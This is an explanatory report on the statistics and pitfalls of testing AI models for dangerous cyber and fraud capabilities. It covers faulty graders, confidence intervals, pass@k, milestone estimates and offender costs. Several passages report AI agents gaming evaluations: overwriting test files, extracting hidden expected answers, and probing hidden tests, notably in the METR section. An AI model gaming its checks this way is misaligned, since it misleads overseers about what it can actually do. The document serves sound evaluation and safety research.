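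A plausibility claim can rest on one run, so one mistaken run can be enough to sink it.

| How a success can be false | Main check |
|---|---|
| A person helped | Read the full transcript, including everything the tester typed, and repeat the run without help |
| The prompt contained the answer | Remove the hint and run the test again |
| The model saw the answer in training or looked it up | Use a fresh task that postdates the training data, and cut off the internet |
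| The agent cheated | Read the transcript, close the shortcut and repeat the run |
| The grader was faulty | Try it on known failures and known successes, and inspect some results by hand |
| The model invented its output | Reproduce the result independently on a clean machine |

Human help is easy to miss because summaries tend to leave it out. A tester who answers a question halfway through, or tells the agent that its last step was wrong, may not think of this as help. It is also unclear how much people helped GPT-4 in the often repeated story of it getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Readers can only tell how much help a model had from a complete transcript.

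Faulty graders are common even in well-known tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound test of an agent. The task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and the grader should pass an attempt only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

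In one benchmark, agents handled requests from airline customers. Some requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that couldn't be changed, and the grader counted these as successes if the booking records stayed the same. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than one built on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. In a benchmark of programming jobs, agents could score 100% without doing any of the work by replacing the files that contained the tests.

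Two simple trials would expose many such faults before the real test begins. The testers can run an agent that does nothing, which the grader should fail, and a script that carries out a known solution, which it should pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend such a script, and also advise looking closely at odd patterns. Agents that succeed only on the hardest tasks have probably found a shortcut, and easy tasks that agents always fail may be impossible. Impossible tasks can hide real abilities. In one collection, changes to live websites had broken some tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

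Invented output describes a result that the model never obtained. It may state that a program ran when it didn't, or contain the words the grader checks for. This is hardest to catch in tasks that end in written advice, because a made-up procedure can look real to anyone but an expert.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) describe unusually careful checks in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. The team, at Anthropic, tested whether the company's Claude models could write working attacks on known software flaws. In the Firefox tests, an attack counted only if it read a random secret from a file that it shouldn't have been able to reach. It also had to work on the flawed version of the software and fail on the repaired version, which showed that the model had exploited the intended flaw. In the Windows tests, the graders rebuilt each attack and ran it on a machine that the agent had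 never touched. The expected output included a value that changed with every run, so the agent couldn't write it into the attack in advance. Another model checked the transcripts for cheating.

Testers can try to reproduce a success by running the agent again from the beginning or by rerunning the program it wrote. A real success may be rare, so a failed second attempt by the agent doesn't show that the first success was false. But if the program no longer works on a clean machine, something was wrong with the original result. Xiao and colleagues' graders reran the programs.

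Removing a hint shows how much of the earlier success depended on it. This narrows the claim but doesn't make the success false.

### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, one of the best-known demonstrations of AI hacking, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tried removing a hint. A one-day vulnerability is a software flaw that has become public but that some users haven't yet repaired. The team collected 15 such flaws, 14 from a public database and one from an academic paper, and set up the flawed programs in isolated environments. Their GPT-4 agent could browse websites, use a command line, write and run code, and search the web. They gave it the published description of each flaw and told it to exploit the flaw.

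The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, which is the widely quoted 87%. This is an at-least-once score, often written pass@5, because the agent had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one success. Across all attempts, 40% succeeded. Nine other language models and two standard vulnerability scanners scored zero, although the researchers couldn't run the scanners on several of the cases. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7%.

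Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. They also addressed the concern that GPT-4 had memorised the answers. The model exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended.

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, accepted that memorisation was an important concern but pointed to another way the agent could have got the answer. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he reports finding public instructions for exploiting 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. Each flaw's official database entry linked to these instructions, and the agent could search the web, so Rohlf thinks it probably found and followed them. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no internet access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public instructions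 contained.

Without the description of the flaw, the agent also wouldn't have known what to search for. So the drop from 87% to 7% could mean either that GPT-4 could work out an attack once it knew the flaw or that it could look one up.

Another result in the paper gives Rohlf's reading some support. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If the descriptions had only told it where to look, it should have exploited more of the flaws it identified without them. Five cases are very few, though, and the agent may not have known that its guess was correct.

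Running the agent with the descriptions but without internet access would have separated the two explanations. Fang and colleagues didn't report such a test, and Rohlf's single attempt can't replace it. Outsiders also couldn't check the transcripts to see what the agent had looked up. The team withheld its prompts from the public at OpenAI's request, though it offered them to people who asked, and Rohlf complained that it had released no code or output either. The researchers judged the successes by hand, so readers also had to trust their judgement. Someone Gregory (2024) interviewed for an IBM blog wondered whether the runs had really involved no human intervention, which the transcripts would have shown.

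The experiment still shows that a narrower form of misuse is plausible. An agent with GPT-4, a search engine and the name of a flaw could break into some unpatched software, and criminals also have access to search engines. Fang and colleagues did not show that GPT-4 could devise an attack from a description alone. Rohlf agreed that the agent was useful for automation but objected to calling that an emerging ability to hack.

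### Later tests of the same ability

The same group soon turned to flaws that the agent had no prior information about. Earlier agents did poorly on these, according to the paper's abstract (reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*), and the group proposed using teams of agents instead. *xOffense* (2025), a later paper on automated security testing, reports that the teams exploited up to 42% of 14 real flaws within five attempts, and 18% in one.

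On the larger set of 40 critical flaws in *CVE-Bench*, agents built on GPT-4o did much worse than the 87% reported in 2024. The paper's introduction gives the best result for agents given a description of the flaw as 13% within five attempts, but its results section gives 25%. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published results on the same flaws, lists 12.5%. AutoGPT did better without a description because it sometimes found an easier flaw in the same program than the one being tested. Such a break-in is real, but it doesn't show that the agent could exploit the intended flaw.

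*CyberEvolver* also lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, without the descriptions or the programs' source code. This is a large change in less than a year, even allowing for differences between the tests. But OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and the first version of the test, whose graders had faults. Zhu and colleagues had found that one grader passed an attempt if a certain command appeared in the database's log, whether or not it had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another grader checked whether the attacked website had contacted a forbidden server, but agents could contact the server themselves, which added 10 points. It isn't clear how much of the 90% depends on such faults.

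Xiao and colleagues' results from June 2026 are better evidence, because their models had no internet access and couldn't look up an attack. The models worked from the software maker's repair, which shows what changed in the program, rather than from a description alone. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks from 18 Firefox repairs. It also produced eight attacks that took full control of a Windows machine, from 21 repairs that were all more recent than the models' training data.

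These tests gave the models some help. A fix reveals more about a flaw than a short description does, although real attackers can study fixes too. The Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that runs web programs, and the models started the last stage with a way to crash it that an earlier run had found. Anthropic turned off its public models' safeguards for the tests and reported the figures itself. Even so, Rohlf's objection to the 2024 experiment doesn't apply here. He was right that Fang and colleagues hadn't proved their claim about GPT-4, but newer models do seem able to work out attacks without finding them online.

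### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

In some tests, agents cheat so often that the result depends on how the testers score the cheating. METR (2026) found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

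METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and worked out the figure in three ways:

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows because it took the shortcut. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and puts the estimate far beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends from half a day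 to more than a year of continuous work. All of these methods also depend on METR having caught the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress, which led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but also warns the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

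The usual rule is right for a plausibility demonstration, because an attempt that bypassed the task can't show that the model is able to do it. But the attempt isn't good evidence of inability either, so the testers should close the shortcut and run the task again. They should also keep the transcript, because an agent that finds a hidden answer has shown some skill at reaching information that somebody tried to keep from it. That skill spoils the result of a programming test, but a team worried about hacking might want to test it next.

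## What a count of successes says about the success rate

Once a success is confirmed, people want to know how often the system would succeed. Testers estimate this rate from the number of successes and the number of attempts, which are both small when attempts are expensive.

The usual mathematics is the binomial model. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance of exactly *s* successes in *n* attempts is then

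> C(*n*, *s*) × *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose which *s* of the *n* attempts succeed.

Testers can't calculate *p* exactly from *s* and *n*, but they can rule out rates that fit the result badly. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which *s* or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which *s* or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of experiments.

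| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

We can learn almost nothing about the success rate from one success in one attempt. A system that succeeds 2.5% of the time will succeed on its first try once in 40, which is unlikely but not astonishing. The result rules out only rates below 2.5%.

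Estimating a success rate from a published count assumes that readers hear about every test. If 40 teams each try a task once with a system whose success rate is 2.5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds. A team that succeeds can publish its result, and its readers will see one success in one attempt and probably never learn of the other 39 attempts.

Stopping at the first success makes sense when the aim is only to show plausibility, but it also distorts the estimated success rate. If the true rate is 10% and testers stop at the first success, then divide one by the number of attempts, their estimate will average 26%. The average is too high because a success on the first try gives an estimate of 100%, which is 90 points too high, while a long run of failures can make the estimate at most 10 points too low. If the testers also changed the prompt or tools along the way,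 the total isn't the success rate of any one system. Testers can avoid both problems by leaving the successful system unchanged, deciding on a number of new attempts in advance, and counting only those.

### At least one success in several attempts

An offender who can retry may need only one success. The chance that an attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

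> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A success rate of 1% gives a 10% chance of at least one success over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. Whether anyone would pay for 300 attempts depends on the cost per success.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines pass@k for a single task by this formula, and for a set of tasks as the average across them. Since testers don't know *p*, they have to estimate pass@k from their results. If they have made *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, they can work out what would have happened had they made only *k* of them. Of all the ways to pick *k* attempts from the *n*, some contain only failures, and the rest contain at least one success. The estimate is the share with at least one success:

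> 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting the observed rate of 30% into the earlier formula gives 83%, and this shortcut is too low on average. But the choice of estimator matters much less here than the shortage of data. The interval for 3 in 10 runs from 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a pass@5 between 29% and more than 99%.

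Testers can't work out the success rate on each task from an average pass@k. If a system always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its pass@k is 50% for every value of *k*. A system that solves every task half the time has the same average success rate, but its pass@5 is 97%. Real results tend to lie between these extremes. The teams of agents described earlier exploited 18% of 14 flaws in one attempt and 42% within five. If the rate had been 18% on every flaw, they should have exploited about 63% within five attempts. The shortfall suggests the successes clustered on the easier flaws, though 14 flaws are too few to be sure.

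Some evaluators also report pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on what a model can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one. A system with a 70% success rate has a pass@5 of 99.8% and a pass^5 of 17%, so two accurate reports could give very different impressions of the same system by using different metrics.

Interpreting a pass@k score also requires knowing the token budget for each attempt, because more attempts help only if each is long enough to make progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the average score on a set of hard expert-knowledge questions from 42% to 61%. But on a set of difficult mathematics problems,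 three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

### When every attempt fails

If the success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result, testers set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The entire 5% risk of error is placed at the upper limit, because zero successes can't rule out a rate of zero.

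Ten failures in ten attempts are therefore consistent with any success rate up to 26% (the approximation is a little rough for so few attempts), and a hundred failures in a hundred attempts with any rate up to 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. If all 20 agreed attempts in the hacking test failed, the success rate could still be as high as 14%.

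Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports that a leading model solved one cyber challenge involving badly used cryptography in 1.7% of attempts. At that rate, a team that tried ten times would have had an 84% chance of seeing no successes.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. Evaluators choose a threshold, the success rate at which they would start to worry, and then test whether the results are good enough evidence that the true rate is below it. With a threshold of 1%, they need 299 attempts if none succeeds, or 473 if they allow for one success.

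A test can be too small to show that a model is below the threshold even when it is. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, there is only a 22% chance that 299 attempts will all fail. If it is 0.1%, the chance rises to 74%. Twenty attempts can never show that a rate is below 1%. Statisticians call a test underpowered when it has little chance of reaching the right conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them.

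They also propose checking the evidence after each attempt and stopping when it is strong enough, under rules set before the test. This takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. Another of their corrections, for testing many capabilities, requires more attempts. Evaluators who test for 20 dangerous capabilities, with a 5% risk of error on each, could easily clear a model wrongly on at least one. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20, which raises the number of failed attempts needed for each capability from about 300 to about 600.

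The threshold should depend on how many attempts offenders will make. At a success rate just under 1%, somebody who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If offenders might make 10,000 attempts in total, keeping the chance of any success below 10% requires a rate of about one in 95,000. Showing that directly would take about 284,000 attempts without a success.

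### When the attempts or the prompts are unrepresentative

All these calculations assume independent attempts. If testers collect 300 failures by running ten prompts 30 times each, and any given prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information. The testers can then say only that fewer than 26% of such prompts would work, rather than the 1% they would get from 300 independent attempts. Repeats of one prompt usually do vary, so the problem is less extreme, but the number of attempts still overstates the evidence. Agents that share files or messages cause a similar problem, as does a fault in the test environment that ruins every run.

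Real attackers' attempts aren't always independent either. Irregular points out that a failed attack on a closely watched target can alert its defenders or permanently close that route. In that case, the at-least-once formula overstates the attacker's chances against that target, though it may still suit someone who attacks many poorly defended targets.

A harder problem is that *p* is different for an offender with a better prompt, and a narrow interval around the testers' rate doesn't account for that difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. Evaluators can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks don't come from a test set, and the system could do much better on them.

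*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the estimate of a system's danger is the most severe level that any test detects. The estimate falls further below the true level where tests are sparse, so it is least reliable for new dangers that few people know how to test for. Repeating the existing tests does not correct this, however many times it is done.

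### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The Last Ones, the simulated company network that no model could finish on fewer than 30 million tokens, shows how much ten attempts can establish. The agent has to break into one machine after another to steal data from a protected internal database, an attack that McFadyen and colleagues describe as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent gets ordinary security-testing tools and up to 100 million tokens per run.

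In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

| System | Completed attempts | Exact 95% interval for the rate |
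|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

All three results in the table are consistent with a single success rate of, say, 45%, because their intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so a direct comparison is also needed. By Fisher's exact test, if two systems had the same success rate and nine successes in 20 attempts between them, a gap at least this large would appear 37% of the time. The table therefore does not establish that Anthropic doubled its model's success rate or pulled ahead of OpenAI. It also does not show that GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview are equally good, even though they tied, because one could have a rate of 10% and the other 60%.

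It would take roughly 40 to 50 runs of each system to reliably tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 a run for earlier tests on this network. At that price, the comparison would cost less than $10,000, which isn't much for a government institute that wants to know whether a model has improved. Newer models may cost more to run.

Other evidence suggests that the newer version was better. It finished a second AISI network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never finished it. Counting the steps completed in each run gives more information than recording only a pass or fail. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model AISI had tested by April.

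Three completed runs are more than enough for a plausibility demonstration. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access, but did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. A thousand runs would give a precise success rate for a network without defenders, but the rate against a defended network would still be unknown.

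### Three scenarios out of thirteen

In October 2026, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI that anyone can download, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Reuters, in The Straits Times). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

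Two very different models could get the same at-least-once score of 3 in 13. For example, one might have a 5% chance of success on every scenario, while the other might solve three scenarios every time and never solve the other ten.

| Attempts per scenario | Expected scenarios solved, 5% rate on all 13 | Scenarios solved, three reliable and ten impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3 |
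| 20 | 8.3 | 3 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 3 |

With five attempts per scenario, the two models get about the same score. But an offender could rely on the second model for three kinds of attack, while the first would fail 19 times out of 20 on each. If offenders can make 50 attempts per scenario, the first model is more worrying, because it would solve nearly every scenario. Reporting the total number of successes would distinguish the models, since in 65 attempts the first should succeed about three times and the second exactly 15 times.

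The Straits Times doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario. Without that number, nobody can tell whether GLM-5.3 is more like the first model or the second, or convert its score into a success rate. The story also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The gap between the two scores is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in ability, but the tests weren't identical, and any difference in the number of attempts would also affect the comparison.

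The same story also reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos model. These percentages are shares of attempts, so they estimate success rates directly, but on a different task. The two tests measured different things, so the difference between 12% and 3 in 13 doesn't mean that they disagree.

It is also hard to compare GLM-5.3 with its predecessor. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in its suite of multi-stage attacks, though it often got through the early stages. The Straits Times doesn't say whether the 13 scenarios came from that suite. Even if they did, an increase from none to three wouldn't necessarily mean that the newer model had gained a new ability. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt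 would have a 52% chance of solving none of the 13 scenarios in five attempts each. At 5% per attempt, it would solve about three on average.

Requiring more than one success makes such scores less dependent on luck. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, which they say rules out lucky one-offs. Under that rule, the invented model with a 5% rate would have only a 2% chance of getting credit for each scenario, while the reliable one would still get credit for all three. The rule works well for tracking steady progress between models, but it is too strict for a plausibility demonstration, which needs only one success.

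### Estimating very low rates

When a system almost never completes a task, repeating the whole task until it succeeds may be too expensive. Testers often divide the task into milestones instead and start the agent from a prepared point before each one. If the chance of passing each milestone doesn't depend on how the agent got there, the chance of completing the task is the product of the separate chances. A model that passes each of nine milestones half the time would complete all nine about once in 512 runs. Testers could estimate the nine rates from 90 short attempts, but would need hundreds of full runs to see one success.

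The method gives very low upper limits on the success rate when the model fails at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 test, by Phuong and colleagues, of skills an AI system might need to spread by itself. One task had four milestones, and two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten unaided attempts at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. Ten failures at the complete task, with no milestones, would have been consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

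That much lower figure depends on the assumptions as well as the data. The Bayesian calculation combined the results with a starting belief that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at each milestone, and it multiplied the four rates together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that the prepared starting points may not resemble the situations an agent reaches by itself, and cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can be lower than the true rate for the complete task.

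Multiplying the success rates measured at each milestone can underestimate how often an agent completes the whole task. Suppose an agent forms a good plan in half its runs and a bad one in the other half, and that it passes all nine milestones with a good plan and none with a bad one. Testers who restart the agent at each milestone will measure nine success rates of 50% and predict one completion in 512 runs. Without the restarts, the agent will finish half the time. The estimate can also be too high, if testers start the agent from a tidier state than it would have reached on its own.

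Another approach is to extrapolate from many inexpensive attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* does this for repeated attempts at the same problems. It uses between one and 100 attempts per problem to predict the score for up to 1,000 attempts, then checks the predictions against a separate set of 10,000 attempts per problem.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied the harder case in which users send many different requests. A request that the model refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and they measured that chance for each request. For much of the work they could calculate it from the model's probabilities for a particular answer, without sampling thousands of answers. They then looked at how the highest chances rose as the number of requests grew.

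One forecasting method takes the ten highest chances of a harmful response among the requests tested and transforms each chance *p* into −log(−log *p*). The transformed values should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Testers who have tried only 900 requests can extend the line to forecast the chance for the most effective request among, say, 90,000. Statistical theory about extreme values gives some reason to expect a line, but only a test can show whether real models follow it.

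The team tested this on Anthropic models from 2024. They generated 100,000 requests for information about each of several dangerous substances, made forecasts from a small part of them and compared the forecasts with the rest. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the single most effective request, 72% came within a factor of ten, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the true chance 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the highest.

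A developer can use a forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten to tell whether a failure is likely to appear once in ten thousand requests or once in a billion, but not to decide between rates of 1% and 5%. The forecasts also depended heavily on which requests happened to be in the small sample, since only the top ten counted. Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, and that the people making them wouldn't adapt to the model's refusals, though a determined offender would.

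The shortcut that lets the method use less computation is also hard to apply to attacks like The Last Ones. An agent can get through the network by many routes, each with thousands of actions and responses, so there is no single answer whose probability the testers could calculate. They would have to run the agent many times or use milestones instead.

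## Whether one success makes a useful tool for an offender

A criminal group that wants a company's customer records will adopt a model only if it works better than the group's current methods. Getting through a simulated network once doesn't show that it does. That depends on how often the model succeeds, what each attempt costs, how much skill it takes to use, how likely it is to get the group caught, and how well the targets defend themselves. If the group can already get into most of its targets with stolen passwords, a model that finds software flaws may add little.

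The most direct way to measure how much a model helps an offender is a trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't, as researchers have done in biology. For crimes like fraud and hacking, most of the evidence comes from costs, graded conversations and records of what criminals do.

### What a success costs

Irregular's expected cost per success combines reliability and cost in one number. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an offender needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the average cost of a success is

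> *c* / *p*

Irregular has published figures for a leading model on two of its challenges. The model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. It solved a longer challenge, which involved exploiting a known flaw and moving between machines, in 4.16% of attempts, at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Many criminals can afford $1,000, so a model that succeeds less than 5% of the time could still be useful to them. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task as practically solved when a success costs so little.

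An offender who wants a 95% chance of success at a task with a low success rate would need to budget about three times the average cost per success. That average is also uncertain when the success rate is estimated from only a few runs. If three of ten runs succeed at $80 each, the average cost per success is about $270, but the 95% interval for the success rate corresponds to a range of about $120 to $1,200.

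An offender's cost per success may also differ from the testers'. It will be higher for an unskilled offender who can't reproduce the testers' software, and it may be lower for a well-equipped one. Because prices change, Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs. It also suggests reporting the amount spent on tasks the model never solved, because a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than a failure after $2.

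### Paying to find out whether it worked

The formula leaves out the cost of checking each attempt. That cost is trivial for stolen customer records but can be high for a chemical procedure, which someone may have to carry out and test. If each check costs *v*, the average cost of a success is (*c* + *v*) / *p*.

This can change which of two models an offender would prefer. The figures here are invented:

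| | Cheap, unreliable model | Expensive, reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $50 | $2,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 20% |
| Average attempts per success | 100 | 5 |
| Cost per success if checking is free | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per success if each check costs $20,000 | about $2 million | $110,000 |

The unreliable model is cheaper for an offender when checks are free, but the reliable one becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $53. With expensive checks, the unreliable model costs about 18 times as much as the reliable one, because the offender pays to investigate 99 failures for every success.

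An offender with some expertise doesn't need to check every attempt fully. If they could dismiss nine in ten of the bad attempts at a glance, using the unreliable model would cost them about $223,000 instead of about $2 million. So although a novice needs the help more, a model that rarely succeeds at a hard-to-check task is more useful to an expert.

### Failed attempts that leave traces

A failed attempt can also alert the target or the police. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of getting the group caught, which ends the operation. The group then has a 17% chance of succeeding before it gets caught if 1% of attempts succeed, and an 83% chance if 20% do, however little each attempt costs.

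A rare success matters most when an offender can retry easily, suffers no consequences for failing and can clearly tell when an attempt has worked. It matters much less to a spy who may get only a few tries at one network.

Using a commercial model can expose an offender, because the company that runs it can read the requests. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-backed group that asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

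### Crimes with several steps

Most crimes require several successes in a row. If an extortion group must complete five steps, from choosing a company to collecting a payment, and has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it has a 59% chance of getting paid. With ten such steps, the chance would be 35%.

The weakest step in a crime limits the value of help with the other steps. If only 2% of an extortion group's victims pay, a model that makes every break-in succeed can't raise the group's chance of getting paid above 2% per target. To gain more than that, the group would have to use the model to attack more targets, and then the limit would be how many extortion attempts the group can manage at once.

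Being able to check each step separately greatly reduces the average cost of a success. Suppose a task has five steps, each of which costs $10 and works half the time. If a group learns only at the end whether everything worked, a full run costs $50 and succeeds once in 32 tries, so a success costs $1,600 on average. If the group can check each step and repeat only the failures, it needs an average of two tries per step and pays $100. Someone who can recognise a failed step may therefore be worth more to the group than a better model.

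### How much help chatbots give fraudsters

AISI tried to measure how useful a model's help would be, as well as whether it would help at all. In February 2026 it published *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues). The team wrote scenarios for three crimes: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive to get an employee to transfer money, and identity theft. Each crime had versions for an offender with few technical skills, a technically skilled offender and an organised group.

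Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed requests, two for each stage of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims. Half the conversations stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other half gave an innocent excuse, such as research for a security presentation. Some also included instructions meant to make the model ignore its safeguards. Law-enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. Across 14 models, this produced 20,088 differently configured requests, and the team ran each one five times.

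Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the replies from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first, actionability, measured whether a reply contained material a fraudster could use, with 2 for generic information and 4 for ready-to-use material. The second, information access, compared the reply with what a web search would provide, with 2 for roughly the same information and 4 for detailed guidance that included troubleshooting. Uncensored models are models that someone has trained further to remove their safeguards.

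| Replies | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| All models, scored 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, scored 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Uncensored models, scored 4 or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provide relatively little uplift unless someone works extensively to bypass their safeguards. Yet if the grades are right, the models produced more than a thousand replies that a fraudster could use immediately, which is more than enough for a plausibility demonstration. A fraudster can also judge a fake dating profile by reading it and easily ask for another, so a low share of usable replies is not much of an obstacle unless the model refuses that request every time.

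The case for limited uplift depends more on what fraudsters could get elsewhere, and the evidence on that is mixed. Almost a third of the replies scored at least 3 for information access, meaning they organised information more efficiently than manual research would. But the experts used their judgement about what a web search would find, and nobody ran one for comparison. Mai and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

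Removing safeguards had a large effect. When the requests came with innocent excuses, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, had the lowest, 1.45. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, concludes that safety alignment, not capability, determines the risk of misuse. That fits these crimes, since writing a dating profile takes little ability. It wouldn't fit an attack on The Last Ones, which a weak model would fail even if it never refused.

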